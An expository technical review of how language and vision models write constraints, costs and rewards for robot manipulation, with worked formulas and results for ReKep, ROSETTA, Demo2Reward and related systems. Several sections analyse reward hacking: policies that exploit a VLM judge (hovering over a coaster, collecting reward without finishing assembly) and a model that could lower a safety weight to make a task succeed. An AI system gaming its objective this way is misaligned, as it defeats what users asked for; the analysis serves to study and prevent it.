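*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, uses a map instead of constraints. It divides the space around a robot arm into 100 × 100 × 100 cells and has the language model GPT-4 write code that gives each cell a value. If the instruction is to open the top drawer without hitting a vase, the code calls an object detector to locate the drawer handle and the vase, then gives high values to cells near the handle and low values to cells near the vase. Other maps set the gripper's orientation, its speed, and where it opens and closes.

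The planner combines the attracting and repelling maps with weights of 2 and 1 and searches greedily for a sequence of positions with a low total cost. It carries out the first step and plans again, five times a second. The robot reuses the same code throughout each part of the task, so it can respond to a moved object without waiting for the language model. In five household tasks with ten trials each, the arm succeeded 88% of the time, and 70% when the experimenters interfered, for example by reopening a drawer the robot had closed. A language model that could only call ready-made movements succeeded in 24% of trials without interference and 0% with it.

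VoxPoser uses hand-set weights of 2 and 1, so the map penalizes approaching the vase but does not forbid it. A map also scores the position of only one thing at a time, such as the gripper. Pouring tea depends on where the spout is relative to the cup and how far the pot tilts, but VoxPoser's planner adds orientation only after choosing positions.

### Pouring tea with ReKep

A year later, *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the map with constraint functions on *keypoints*, which are three-dimensional points on the surfaces of objects, such as the tip of a spout. In the three stages of its tea-pouring task, the robot grasps the teapot's handle, brings the spout over the cup and tilts the pot.

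The system first proposes keypoints from a picture that records both colour and depth. DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, describes the appearance of each patch of the picture with a list of numbers. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, separates the pot from the cup and the counter. Within each outline, a clustering algorithm forms five groups of similar-looking pixels, so the handle and the spout tend to end up in different groups. The centre of each group becomes a candidate keypoint, and the depth reading gives its position in space. The system thins out candidates within 8 centimetres of one another, so a small object may keep only one.

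The software then prints a number on the picture at each candidate and sends the picture, the instruction and a long prompt to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (VLM) from 2024. GPT-4o returns the number of stages and, for each stage, Python functions for the sub-goal constraints and path constraints. The functions do arithmetic on numbered points, such as taking the distance between point 3 and point 7, and contain no measured coordinates. A tracking program supplies the points' positions while the robot moves. *Grounding* a word such as "spout", which means tying it to the right place in the scene, therefore requires GPT-4o to pick the right number.

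For the stage that brings the spout over the cup, one sub-goal constraint and one path constraint could be:

$$f_{\text{sub-goal}} = \bigl\lVert k_{\text{spout}} - (k_{\text{cup}} + 0.10\,\hat z)\bigr\rVert - 0.01 \le 0$$

$$f_{\text{path}} = \frac{\bigl|(k_{\text{spout}} - k_{\text{handle}})\cdot \hat z\bigr|}{\lVert k_{\text{spout}} - k_{\text{handle}}\rVert} - \sin 10^\circ \le 0$$

Each *k* is a keypoint's position in metres, and *ẑ* is the upward unit vector. The sub-goal constraint requires the spout to end within 1 centimetre of a point 10 centimetres above the cup's opening. The path constraint lets the line from handle to spout slope by at most 10 degrees, which keeps the pot upright if those two points start level. The two tolerances are illustrative, but the 10-centimetre height and the requirement that the pot stay upright come from the prompt, which includes tea pouring as a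 worked example. GPT-4o therefore had to match the example to the numbered keypoints, but did not have to work out what pouring tea involves. Most of the other tasks do not appear in the prompt.

The pot could roll sideways about the line from handle to spout without changing the value of this path constraint function, because two points fix a line but not the rotation around it. A third keypoint, such as one on the lid, would rule this out if the pot has one and the VLM uses it.

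The planner turns the constraints into motion by solving two problems in turn. With *e* for the gripper's position and orientation, *t* for the present moment and *g* for the end of the stage, they are:

$$\min_{e_g}\ A_{\text{goal}}(e_g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(k_g)\le 0\ \text{ for every sub-goal constraint}$$

$$\min_{e_t,\dots,e_g}\ A_{\text{path}}(e_t,\dots,e_g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(k_s)\le 0\ \text{ for every path constraint and every } s \text{ from } t \text{ to } g$$

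The planner solves the sub-goal problem to find where the gripper should be at the end of the stage, and the path problem to find a way there. The functions *A* contain auxiliary penalties that the designers wrote. The planner predicts where the keypoints will go by assuming that points on a grasped object move rigidly with the gripper and that all others stay still. This assumption has to hold for only about a tenth of a second, because the cameras track the points 20 times a second and the planner solves both problems again about 10 times a second. The first solution takes about a second because the planner searches the whole workspace. Later solutions are faster because each starts from the previous one.

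Solving the problems separately saves time, but the sub-goal problem doesn't include the path constraints. A pose with the spout in the right place and the pot tipped over would satisfy the sub-goal constraint above, and the path would then have to end in a pose that violates the path constraint. One of the auxiliary costs favours end poses close to the current one, which makes this less likely.

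In every control cycle, the software also checks the path constraints of the current stage. If one fails, the software goes back to the most recent stage whose path constraints hold. If someone moves the cup during pouring, the spout is no longer above it, so the robot levels the pot and lines it up again. If someone takes the pot out of the gripper, the robot returns to the grasping stage, which is always available because it has no path constraints. Backtracking helps only if an earlier stage can restore the broken condition, so the robot can level a tipped pot but can't recover spilled tea.

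### Two gaps in the results

Huang and colleagues tested the system on a single arm with a wheeled base and on a stationary pair of arms. They ran ten trials of each task with VoxPoser, with generated constraints, and with constraints that a person had written. The numbers of successes were:

| Task | VoxPoser | Generated constraints | Human-written constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | 0 | 3 | 8 |
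| Recycle a can | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Tape a box | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fold a sweater | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Pack shoes | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fold a blanket with a person | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **All seven tasks** | **10.0%** | **44.3%** | **68.6%** |
| **Three tasks under disturbances** | **6.7%** | **26.7%** | **46.7%** |

VoxPoser did far worse here than on its own five tasks. The tasks in this comparison, which left out VoxPoser's avoidance and speed maps because they were not needed, depend more on orientation and on coordinating two arms.

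Model-generated constraints did 24 percentage points worse than human-written ones. The gap probably reflects missing or misnumbered keypoints as well as faulty code, since a person who writes a constraint also chooses the keypoints it refers to. With 70 trials per version, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 40 percentage points, assuming the trials are independent.

The other 31 points are lost even when a person writes the constraints. If the VLM's constraints had matched the person's, about 17 of the 39 trials that failed with generated constraints would have succeeded. A stronger VLM than GPT-4o could therefore narrow the gap between generated and human-written constraints, but recovering most of the other 31 points depends on whether the robot can see and carry out what the constraints require.

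In the disturbance tests, an experimenter moved objects by hand while the robot poured tea, taped a box or folded a blanket. Without interference, the success rate on these three tasks was 46.7% with generated constraints and 76.7% with human-written ones. Interference lowered these rates by 20 and 30 percentage points respectively, so good constraints alone were not enough to prevent the drop.

Huang and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found that the point tracker caused the most, because arms and objects kept blocking the cameras' view of the keypoints. This fits the second gap, since human-written constraints rely on the same tracker. The keypoint proposals and the VLM were also common causes, typically because the proposals lacked a point the task needed or the VLM referred to the wrong keypoint number. The optimiser caused fewer failures despite its tight time limit, because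 a task usually has many acceptable solutions. Segmentation, 3D reconstruction and the low-level controller caused the fewest.

In a simulated version of the tea task, a policy trained on 100 scripted demonstrations succeeded in 93% of trials with object positions like those in training, 31% with new positions and 14% with new objects. ReKep, which used no demonstrations, succeeded in 75%, 68% and 72%, respectively. Its generated constraints refer to the spout wherever it is, so moving or replacing the pot has little effect on the success rate.

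The system could not handle longer tasks. For the ten-stage task of preparing a breakfast tray, it could not generate all the keypoints and constraints correctly, and the tracker could not follow all the points. The researchers instead wrote the constraints and marked the keypoints by hand, and located the points only at the start of each stage.

An operator judged success by a written criterion for each task. A tea trial counted as a success if the pot stayed upright until the pouring stage and ended with its spout tilted over the cup's opening. This criterion is nearly the same as the constraints and does not require any tea to reach the cup.

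### Safety and efficiency in hand-written costs

The prompt for ReKep tells GPT-4o that it does not need to consider collision avoidance. Auxiliary costs handle this instead, and they are the same for every task apart from a few adjustments. In the sub-goal problem, they penalise poses that come within 15 centimetres of an obstacle, that the arm can't reach, or that are far from the current pose or the previous solution. In the path problem, they penalise collisions, long paths, unreachable poses, contact with the table and sudden changes of plan. With two arms, they also penalise bringing the arms too close together.

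The generated specification therefore leaves out most of what would count as safe or efficient motion. In the book task, success requires the robot not to bump into the shelf or the other books, and the collision cost keeps it away from them. If an arm carried a full cup past a laptop, GPT-4o might generate the requirement that the cup stay upright, but the distance from the laptop would come from the designers' 15-centimetre threshold, which is the same for a laptop as for a napkin. A user could ask for more distance in the instruction, but the constraint could refer only to keypoints on the laptop, not its whole surface.

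Efficiency is handled similarly. The designers set the weight that favours short paths in the path problem, and the user doesn't decide whether speed is a threshold or an objective.

The planner also treats the generated constraints as costs. Although the two problems above contain inequalities, the implementation multiplies each constraint's value by a large weight and adds the result to the auxiliary costs. Suppose the weight is 200 and a pose tips the pot just far enough for the path constraint to reach 0.01. The violation then adds 2 to the total. If the tipped pose also reduces the collision cost by 3, its total is lower than the upright pose's, so the solver selects it and the pot tips. The weights are large to make this rare, but they don't rule it out. The solver also stops after a fixed number of evaluations, even if it hasn't found a pose that meets every condition.

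Some tasks lack even these protections. The researchers switched off collision checking for all tasks with deformable objects, and the prompt advises the model against path constraints for such objects. In the blanket task, a person stands opposite the robot and holds the other two corners, but a model that followed the prompt would not constrain the motion between the start and end of a stage.

### Choosing among safety costs for two arms

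SafeBimanual gives a VLM some influence over safety but does not let it write the formulas. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBimanual*, examined 1,320 demonstrations of two-armed tasks and found that five patterns covered over 96% of the unsafe interactions between the arms. Held objects collide, held objects are out of line with each other, a gripper pokes an object, two grippers pull an object apart, or the grippers collide. The researchers wrote a cost for each. For pulling apart, it is

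$$C_{\text{tear}} = \bigl(\lVert p_{\text{left}} - p_{\text{right}}\rVert - d_0\bigr)^2$$

where the *p* are the positions of the gripper tips and *d*₀ is the distance between them when they first grasped the object. At each stage, GPT-4o looks at the scene, names the most likely danger, switches on the matching costs and picks the keypoints to which they apply.

The costs steer a *diffusion policy* instead of going to a motion planner. A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations and produces actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. During the last few steps, the software shifts the actions in the direction that lowers the selected costs. The method therefore still needs demonstrations, and in the simulated tests each policy had 50 per task.

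Selecting the costs matters because some of them conflict with the task. The cost for colliding grippers is the negative of the distance between them, so it always pushes them further apart, even when they are already far from each other. This works against a handover, where the grippers have to come together. Deng and colleagues tested cost selection on eight simulated tasks. With all five costs weighted equally, 19.4% of attempts succeeded and 42.5% included something unsafe, hardly better than the 20.7% and 45.6% for the policy without safety costs. When GPT-4o chose the costs after reasoning step by step, the figures were 35.5% and 19.8%. Without the step-by-step reasoning, they were 25.6% and 36.9%.

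Across three different policies, the method raised average success from 37% to 51% and reduced the share of unsafe attempts from 44% to 25%. In four tasks on a real humanoid robot, success rose by 32.5 percentage points and unsafe interactions fell by 30. In the simulated tests, an attempt counts as successful only if nothing unsafe happens, so preventing unsafe events can raise the success rate even if the robot completes the task no more often. The danger measure covers only the five patterns for which the researchers wrote costs, so it would not count a robot knocking over a glass on the table with its elbow.

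### Relations between parts of objects

A few points describe a teapot well enough, but tasks involving a knife blade or a fridge door also depend on edges, planes and axes. In *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the VLM states geometric relations between parts of objects. When the robot holds a knife ready over a carrot, for example, the blade must be perpendicular to the carrot's axis and to the table, and the knife's centre must be 10 centimetres above the carrot's. Segment Anything proposes outlines, and the VLM picks the one that best matches a part such as "the knife blade" and writes code to trim it. The VLM then turns each relation into a cost function on the parts' three-dimensional points. The function is 0 when the relation holds exactly and positive otherwise.

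The solver minimises the average of these costs, plus 0.02 times the distance the gripper moves and 0.075 times the angle it turns. The researchers set both numbers by hand to discourage needless motion, and their effect depends on how the VLM writes a cost. Suppose the only cost is the distance to a target in metres. Each metre of progress then subtracts 1 from the total and adds 0.02, so the gripper goes all the way. If the VLM writes the squared distance instead, the amount subtracted per metre shrinks as the gripper approaches. With *d* for the remaining distance, the gripper stops where 2*d* = 0.02, which is 1 centimetre short of the target. If the squared distance is one of three averaged costs and the other two don't depend on this movement, the gripper stops 3 centimetres short. Both versions are 0 at the target, so a person who checked only what the code requires would not notice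 the difference.

On four simulated tasks with five trials each, GeoManip succeeded 60% of the time and ReKep 20%. Half of that difference comes from opening a fridge, where GeoManip succeeded in four trials and ReKep in none. Huang and colleagues had left hinged objects out of their ReKep study because such objects required more spatial reasoning than VLMs could then provide. On a real arm, GeoManip succeeded in 65% of 40 trials, while OpenVLA succeeded in 15% after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a policy built on a VLM that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. On six tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, GeoManip reached 71.1%, against 59.8% for the best trained method. The 71.1% is probably inflated, because Tang and colleagues reported the best of three camera positions and supplied exact outlines for objects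 too small for the VLM to identify.

In one example from Tang and colleagues, the code worked as intended but the specification was wrong. Told to open a box, the VLM treated it as a drawer and required the flap to move away from the box's centre. After a user uploaded a video of a person opening the box, the VLM rewrote the constraint so that the flap lifted and turned about its edge. This correction depended on someone noticing the problem and knowing what to show. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fails when the VLM leaves out a constraint the task needs.

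### Generated videos as a starting point

A planner can also fail with correct constraints if it starts its search from a bad path. Suppose the straight path to a target runs through a water bottle. The robot can pass the bottle on either side, but a small shift in either direction still hits it. A solver that improves its path by small changes may get stuck on a path that hits the bottle.

*EmboAlign* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) takes the first guess from a video-generation model. Given a picture of the scene and the instruction, the model produces a batch of clips that show how the task might unfold. Such clips often contain impossible events, such as a block that changes shape or vanishes. A second model, trained to predict how videos continue, ranks the clips by how predictable their motion is. A VLM also writes keypoint constraints in the same form as ReKep's. The software tracks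 the keypoints through each clip in order of rank, estimates their depth and accepts the first clip whose total constraint violation is below a threshold.

The software then converts the motion in the clip into a gripper trajectory ξ⁽⁰⁾ and refines it by minimising

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{t}\max\bigl(0,\ c(k_t)\bigr)^2 + \mu \sum_{t}\bigl\lVert \xi_t - \xi^{(0)}_t\bigr\rVert^2$$

where *c* runs over the constraints and μ sets how closely the result must follow the video. The formula counts every constraint at every moment, including conditions that only need to hold at the end. A requirement that a block sit on its target therefore adds a penalty from the first moment, when the block is still across the table. As written, this favours clips in which the block arrives early, whether or not anyone wants haste.

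In ten trials of each of six tasks on a real robot arm, EmboAlign succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 21.7% for ReKep and 25.0% for NovaFlow, which follows generated videos without checking them against constraints. ReKep scored higher in its own study, but that study used different tasks and a different robot, so the two figures can't be compared directly. When Zhang and colleagues tested parts of EmboAlign separately, constraints alone succeeded 28.3% of the time and videos alone 23.3%. Using constraints to choose the video raised success to 48.3%, and also using them to refine the motion raised it to 68.3%. In this system, then, generated constraints helped about as much by rejecting bad plans as by correcting the chosen one.

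In one of the six tasks, the arm had to put down a block without touching a water bottle. EmboAlign succeeded in eight trials and ReKep in one. EmboAlign's formula has no separate collision cost, so only the video and the generated constraints keep the arm away from the bottle. This gives the VLM more control over safety than it has in ReKep, but nothing else in the formula prevents a collision with an obstacle that neither the video nor the constraints account for.

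Six of the 19 failed trials came from videos with subtle errors that passed the constraint check. In five, the VLM misread the keypoint numbers, mostly where labels overlapped or were close together. Three came from errors in converting the video into gripper motion, three from depth estimates and two from other causes. Grounding by numbered marks was therefore still a substantial source of failure two years after ReKep.

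### Revising the costs during contact

The systems that plan with keypoints or object parts assume that an object moves only when the gripper holds it. The assumption fails when a robot has to tip a thin board up against a wall before grasping it, because the robot must push the board without holding it. How the board responds depends on its weight and friction, which a camera cannot measure.

Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), in *CoRAL*, start with guesses. A VLM looks at the scene and estimates each object's mass and friction, for instance by distinguishing a heavy metal tool from a light foam block. A language model then writes a cost function for the planner. One of their examples adds up the following at each moment *t*:

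$$w_d\,\lVert p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{object}}(t)\rVert^2 + w_c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{no contact}] + w_u\,\lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

The objective penalises distance from the target, loss of contact and large movement commands *u*. The language model chooses the terms and their weights, so it also decides how heavily to penalise large movements, whereas ReKep fixes this in advance. The model also suggests a region of the object to touch. Because the model's coordinates are imprecise, the software enlarges that region and treats a contact point within it as a preference rather than a requirement.

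The planner simulates many random variations of the current plan and averages them, giving more weight to the ones that score better. It does this ten times a second, while a faster controller keeps the arm compliant during contact. After a set number of failed attempts, the language model receives a record of what happened. If the object moved less than the simulation predicted, the model can raise its estimate of the object's mass. It can also change the weights or propose a different place to push. The system stores plans that worked and reuses them for similar tasks.

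CoRAL needs a 3D model of every object in advance, a requirement that ReKep had removed. Cicek and colleagues report that on contact tasks new to the systems, CoRAL raised success rates by over 50% on average compared with VLAs and other planners built on large models. They also ran it on a real robot arm.

Because the cost function is a weighted sum, it has the same difficulties as reward weights, although a model now adjusts the weights when the robot fails at the task. If a high weight on gentle contact keeps the robot from turning the board over, the model could lower that weight to make the next attempt succeed. But the person who gave the instruction may have cared more about protecting the board than about turning it over.

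## Training policies on objectives that a model writes or scores

Reinforcement learning can find movements that are hard to plan, such as squeezing a trigger while aiming a bottle, but it also tends to find behaviour that scores well without being what the person wanted. A model can supply the training objective by writing reward code, constraints or costs, or by scoring images of the robot.

### Reward code from language

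Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 a set of reward terms that people had already written and let it choose the numbers. The reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\bigl(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\bigr)$$

Each *r*ᵢ measures the gap between a quantity and its target ψᵢ, such as a robot's actual and intended body height, and *n*ᵢ turns the gap into a penalty. GPT-4 sets the targets and the weights *w*ᵢ. It uses a template to expand the instruction into a description of the motion, then turns the description into code. A planner, rather than a trained policy, computes the movement while the user watches and adds corrections. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. A system in which the language model combined ready-made movements handled 50%.

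Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in the same year, lets the language model write the terms as well. The model receives a task description and the simulator's code and writes a reward function. The software trains a policy on that reward and measures how well the policy performs, and the model revises the code in light of the results. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, write the problem that such a loop solves as

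$$\max_R\ F\bigl(A(R)\bigr)$$

where *A*(*R*) is the policy that training produces from the reward *R*, and *F* is a fitness function that measures success. A person still has to define *F* in advance. This is easier than writing a reward. For the cup, *F* could be 1 if the cup ends upright on its coaster and 0 otherwise, whereas a reward also has to guide the arm towards the cup. But revision improves only what *F* measures. If the arm slops coffee on the way and *F* ignores it, nothing in the loop favours a reward that prevents it.

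ROSETTA replaces *F* with the satisfaction of a user whose wishes may change. The user watches a video of the current policy and comments on it in ordinary language, and GPT-4o interprets the comment in context. For example, one user asked whether the robot could start further back, and later wrote "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o expanded this into a request to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back. After interpreting a comment, GPT-4o divides the task into stages, and another language model, o1-mini, writes the reward code. Each time, the software trains policies on up to three variants of the code, and the user picks one from the videos.

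When a user complained that the robot was far too fast, the resulting code subtracted 0.5 from the reward at every step when a speed exceeded 0.02, though the user had supplied neither number. Whether a penalty of 0.5 is enough to slow the robot down depends on the other reward terms, as it does when an engineer sets the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 comments in five simulated environments. Users were more satisfied with the new policy than with the previous one in 86% of cases, and the policies succeeded 87% of the time on average. Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, did about as well as ROSETTA when users corrected how the robot did the same task, but worse when users changed the task. All three systems had only one round per comment, although Eureka and Text2Reward rely on several rounds to refine a fixed goal. On a real arm that rearranged cubes, ROSETTA's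 policies succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after one comment and 80% after a second.

The generated code also defines success, so these success rates don't measure how often the robot did what the user asked. When a comment was oddly phrased, ROSETTA sometimes returned the previous reward almost unchanged, and the policy succeeded at something the user had not asked for. In another case, a user wanted the robot to push a ball to a spot next to a bin instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked it up, because the bonus for success outweighed the penalty for opening the gripper. The user preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the spot. Overall, only 66% of the policies that users chose had the highest success rate among the options.

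### From contact points to a trained hand

Reward code refers to variables in the simulator, such as an object's position, but the simulator has no variable for where the trigger is on an unfamiliar spray bottle. *CoDex* (Jiang, Reger and Martín-Martín, 2026) uses a VLM to supply this geometry as constraints, so that a robot hand can learn to use the bottle without demonstrations.

The system starts with an instruction, such as "spray the plant", and a colour and depth image. It builds a 3D model of the spray bottle. A VLM names the parts that matter, here the trigger and the nozzle, and a second model marks them in the image. The system transfers the marks to the 3D model and assumes that the finger should press straight into the surface at the marked point.

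The VLM also searches for a target pose for the bottle, starting from one based on the positions of the nozzle and the plant. In each of six rounds, it proposes ten new poses, guided by earlier scores, and scores each one from computer-generated pictures. The system keeps the pose with the highest score.

An optimiser then looks for a grasp. With *q* for the configuration of the hand, its main conditions are

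$$\max_q\ \ell(q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_{\min}-\ell(q)\le 0,\quad \lVert p_{\text{tip}}(q)-p_{\text{press}}\rVert-\delta\le 0,\quad \cos\alpha-\cos\theta(q)\le 0$$

Here ℓ measures how well the grasp withstands forces on the object. One fingertip must be within a distance δ of the pressing point, and the angle θ between its pad and the correct pressing direction must be at most α. Other constraints keep the fingers on the surface and rule out collisions.

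These grasps can hold a bottle still, but the optimiser doesn't account for what happens when the arm lifts, turns and squeezes it. Reinforcement learning in simulation therefore adjusts the grasps, which takes about an hour. Of the 38 numbers the policy outputs, 16 shift the finger joints in the grasp, 16 shape the hand before contact, and six adjust the hand's position and orientation. The robot uses these numbers in a fixed sequence of movements to approach the bottle, close its fingers, and carry the bottle to the target pose while pressing the trigger.

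At this stage, the constraints become a reward again. Training maximises a weighted sum of terms for keeping the object steady in the hand, lifting it upright, keeping a finger near the pressing point and pushing hard enough in the right direction, plus bonuses for finishing each stage and the whole task. The terms are meant to suit every object, so that nobody has to write a new reward for each one. Jiang and colleagues do not give the weights, say who set them or describe a Lagrange multiplier that would adjust them. The optimiser rejects any grasp in which the fingertip is further than δ from the pressing point, but the policy can move the finger beyond that distance if a steadier grip increases the reward more than the worse finger position reduces it.

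On a real arm and hand, 73% of trials succeeded across six tasks with five trials each. With the best optimised grasp and no further training, 33% succeeded, because small shifts of the object often moved the finger off the trigger. With trained policies but target poses from an earlier VLM method, none succeeded, because the object was never in the right place, although the hand could often work the mechanism.

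Eight of the 30 trials failed. In five of these, the robot's finger never properly pressed the small button on a flashlight. The target pose was also a common problem, and seven of the eight failures included incorrect object motion. In some trials, the flashlight seemed to point at the toy in the picture the VLM scored but missed it in three dimensions. In others, the pose and the grasp were each reasonable, but the arm could not achieve both. The search selects the highest-scoring of about 60 poses, so it can choose one that only looks right. For the spraying task, people gave higher ratings to poses from a version that moved the bottle only along the nozzle's axis. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this restriction removed many of the misleading candidates.

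### Cost code that is stricter than the rule

Language models can also write a cost for training when the data contain no accidents. An operator who always stops a robot just before a collision produces such data. The last recorded state looks safe, even if the robot was already moving too fast to stop in time. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to identify such states by estimating

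$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t)$$

where *h* is the constraint function and the rollout starts in state *s*. If *V* is positive, even the best policy will eventually break the rule.

Estimating *V* requires examples of violations, so the system generates them. It learns from the recordings how the robot moves, simulates short continuations, and uses cost code to label the unsafe states. A language model writes this code from a description of the rule and is instructed to make it stricter than the rule.

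The extra strictness compensates for errors in the learned model. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so at 0.9 metres a collision is already unavoidable. Even with full braking, the robot hits the wall after about 1.4 seconds. At ten steps per second, the learned model has to be accurate for 14 steps to predict the collision. If the cost code flags every position within 0.5 metres of the wall, the robot reaches the flagged zone after about five steps, so the model has to be accurate only for that long to predict a violation. However, the robot must then start braking 1.5 metres from the wall instead of 1.

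The software tests the code on up to 100 unsafe samples per task and requests a new version if the code misses any. It then checks that the share of safe data the code flags is within a set range. A person supplies the rule, the unsafe samples and the range, and the range determines how cautious the code will be. Dropping either the instruction to be strict or these checks made the policies less safe.

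Xue and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated navigation and speed tasks, none with a robot arm. Combined with one existing algorithm, it reduced the average cost score from 10.7 to 0.6 and increased the number of safe tasks from 0 to 15. A task counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1, which corresponds to a total cost of 10 per episode, although the formal problem allows no violations. The average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the data. In several tasks it was close to zero, so the policy earned about as little reward as the worst recording.

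### Why false positives do more harm than noise

A VLM can also judge from a video of an attempt whether the robot has finished the task. This requires only a camera and an instruction, but the VLM's mistakes become part of the objective.

Suppose an arm is learning to set a cup on a coaster and succeeds in 60% of careful attempts. It could also hover, holding the cup just above the coaster, which is never a success. If the VLM gives a wrong answer at random 20% of the time, careful attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 and hovering earns 0.2, so training still favours setting the cup down. If the VLM is instead always right except about hovering, which it labels a success 90% of the time, hovering earns 0.9 and careful attempts earn 0.6, so training favours hovering. The VLM may look accurate at first because hovering is rare in early attempts, but training makes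 hovering common.

Missed successes do less damage than rewarded failures. If the VLM misses 30% of real successes but never rewards a failure, careful attempts still earn 0.42 and hovering earns nothing, so the robot learns the right behaviour, though more slowly.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, observed such exploitation in a simulated assembly task. The robot collected more and more reward from a VLM but never completed the task. In a can-moving task, the VLM labeled 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished as successes, often as soon as the robot picked up the can.

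Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the VLM's instruction before training starts and leaves the VLM itself unchanged. It uses three demonstrations for each simulated task and ten for the task on a real robot, with labels that show when the task is complete. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments. A second VLM looks at examples that the first one misjudged and proposes a new instruction. The software keeps it if it improves the score

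$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. For the can, the original instruction scores 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best new instruction rejects every unfinished clip and accepts 68.8% of finished ones, so it scores 1.007. An instruction that makes the VLM reject everything scores 1.000, only slightly less, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times from different starting points.

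The absence of false positives applies only to the clips used in the search. The unfinished clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they don't show failures that a learning robot will produce, such as dropping a can or putting it in the wrong bin. The results of training are a better test. In simulation, Demo2Reward increased success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, it did about as well as a hand-written success criterion. After about 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction may stop working if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

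### Rewarding progress

Researchers have also trained VLMs specifically to score robots, so that a new task needs no new reward model. RoboReward, from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), scores a video from 1 to 5. Robometer, from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), estimates progress towards completing a task. In tests by Gumbsch and colleagues, policies trained on RoboReward's scores solved none of four simulated tasks, whereas policies trained on an ordinary VLM's judgements had some success. Gumbsch and colleagues developed a competing method, so their comparison is weak evidence about RoboReward in general.

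A single judgement at the end of an attempt gives little guidance in a long task such as folding clothes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, reward progress along one successful demonstration. They train a model on ordinary videos to recognise whether two short clips show the same part of an event. Its training examples include reversed clips, so that it learns to distinguish opening a drawer from closing it. While the robot practises, the software compares its latest movements with every clip in the demonstration. If *m* is the score of the best match, ρ is that match's position in the demonstration, from 0 to 1, and δ is a confidence threshold, the progress *p* and the reward *r* are

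$$p_t = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } m \ge \delta \text{ and } \rho > p_{t-1}\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r_t = \mathbf{1}[p_t > p_{t-1}]$$

A robot gets no extra reward for waiting in a promising position or repeatedly returning to it. If its behavior differs from the demonstration, the match is usually too weak to meet the threshold, so it gets no reward.

Each advance earns a reward of 1, whatever its size. A rollout that reaches the end in ten small advances earns 10, while one that takes two large advances earns 2. This favours following the demonstration closely over finding a shortcut, unless discounting or a separate reward for success outweighs the difference.

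Yang and colleagues compared the models on one successful and one failed attempt to fold clothes. An attempt earned a point whenever a model's progress estimate for it reached a new high. The failed attempt earned half as many points as the successful one with RARM, and 88% as many with Robometer. With RARM but without the confidence threshold, the failed attempt earned nearly twice as many points as the successful one.

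They also used the rewards to improve a pretrained VLA on a real two-armed robot. After 90 practice attempts per task, the numbers of successes in 30 test attempts were:

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

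When the robot had to pass an object between its arms, Robometer's detailed scores led to fewer successes than a plain success signal. An unreliable progress estimate can therefore be worse than none. RARM also did best on nine simulated tasks, but every method there also received the true success signal, so those results don't show that its progress reward is enough on its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RARM may miss details that are hard to see, such as whether a grip is stable. Repetitive tasks are also difficult, because the same view can occur at several stages.

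### Scoring danger

The safety signals used in training often register a collision only when it happens. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether image scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, could warn of one earlier. They used simulated driving and racing and a task in which a car has to reach a goal among hazards, but no robot arm.

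They kept two scores separate. One measures how well the picture matches descriptions of desirable states, and it adds a bonus to the reward. The other measures the match with descriptions of danger, such as a car that is about to hit a barrier. It enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier, which normally depends only on the average collision cost *J* and its limit *d*. The multiplier now rises or falls with

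$$(J-d) + \eta\,(\bar c - \tau)$$

where *c̄* is the average danger score, τ is a reference level and η is a weight. In the racing task, *c̄* was 0.624, τ was 0.5 and η was 0.01, so the danger score added about 0.001. Across the training records, *J* typically differed from its limit by about 15. The danger score thus had practically no effect on the multiplier. A larger weight would not have turned it into a warning, because averaging over thousands of steps removes any information about when the danger arose.

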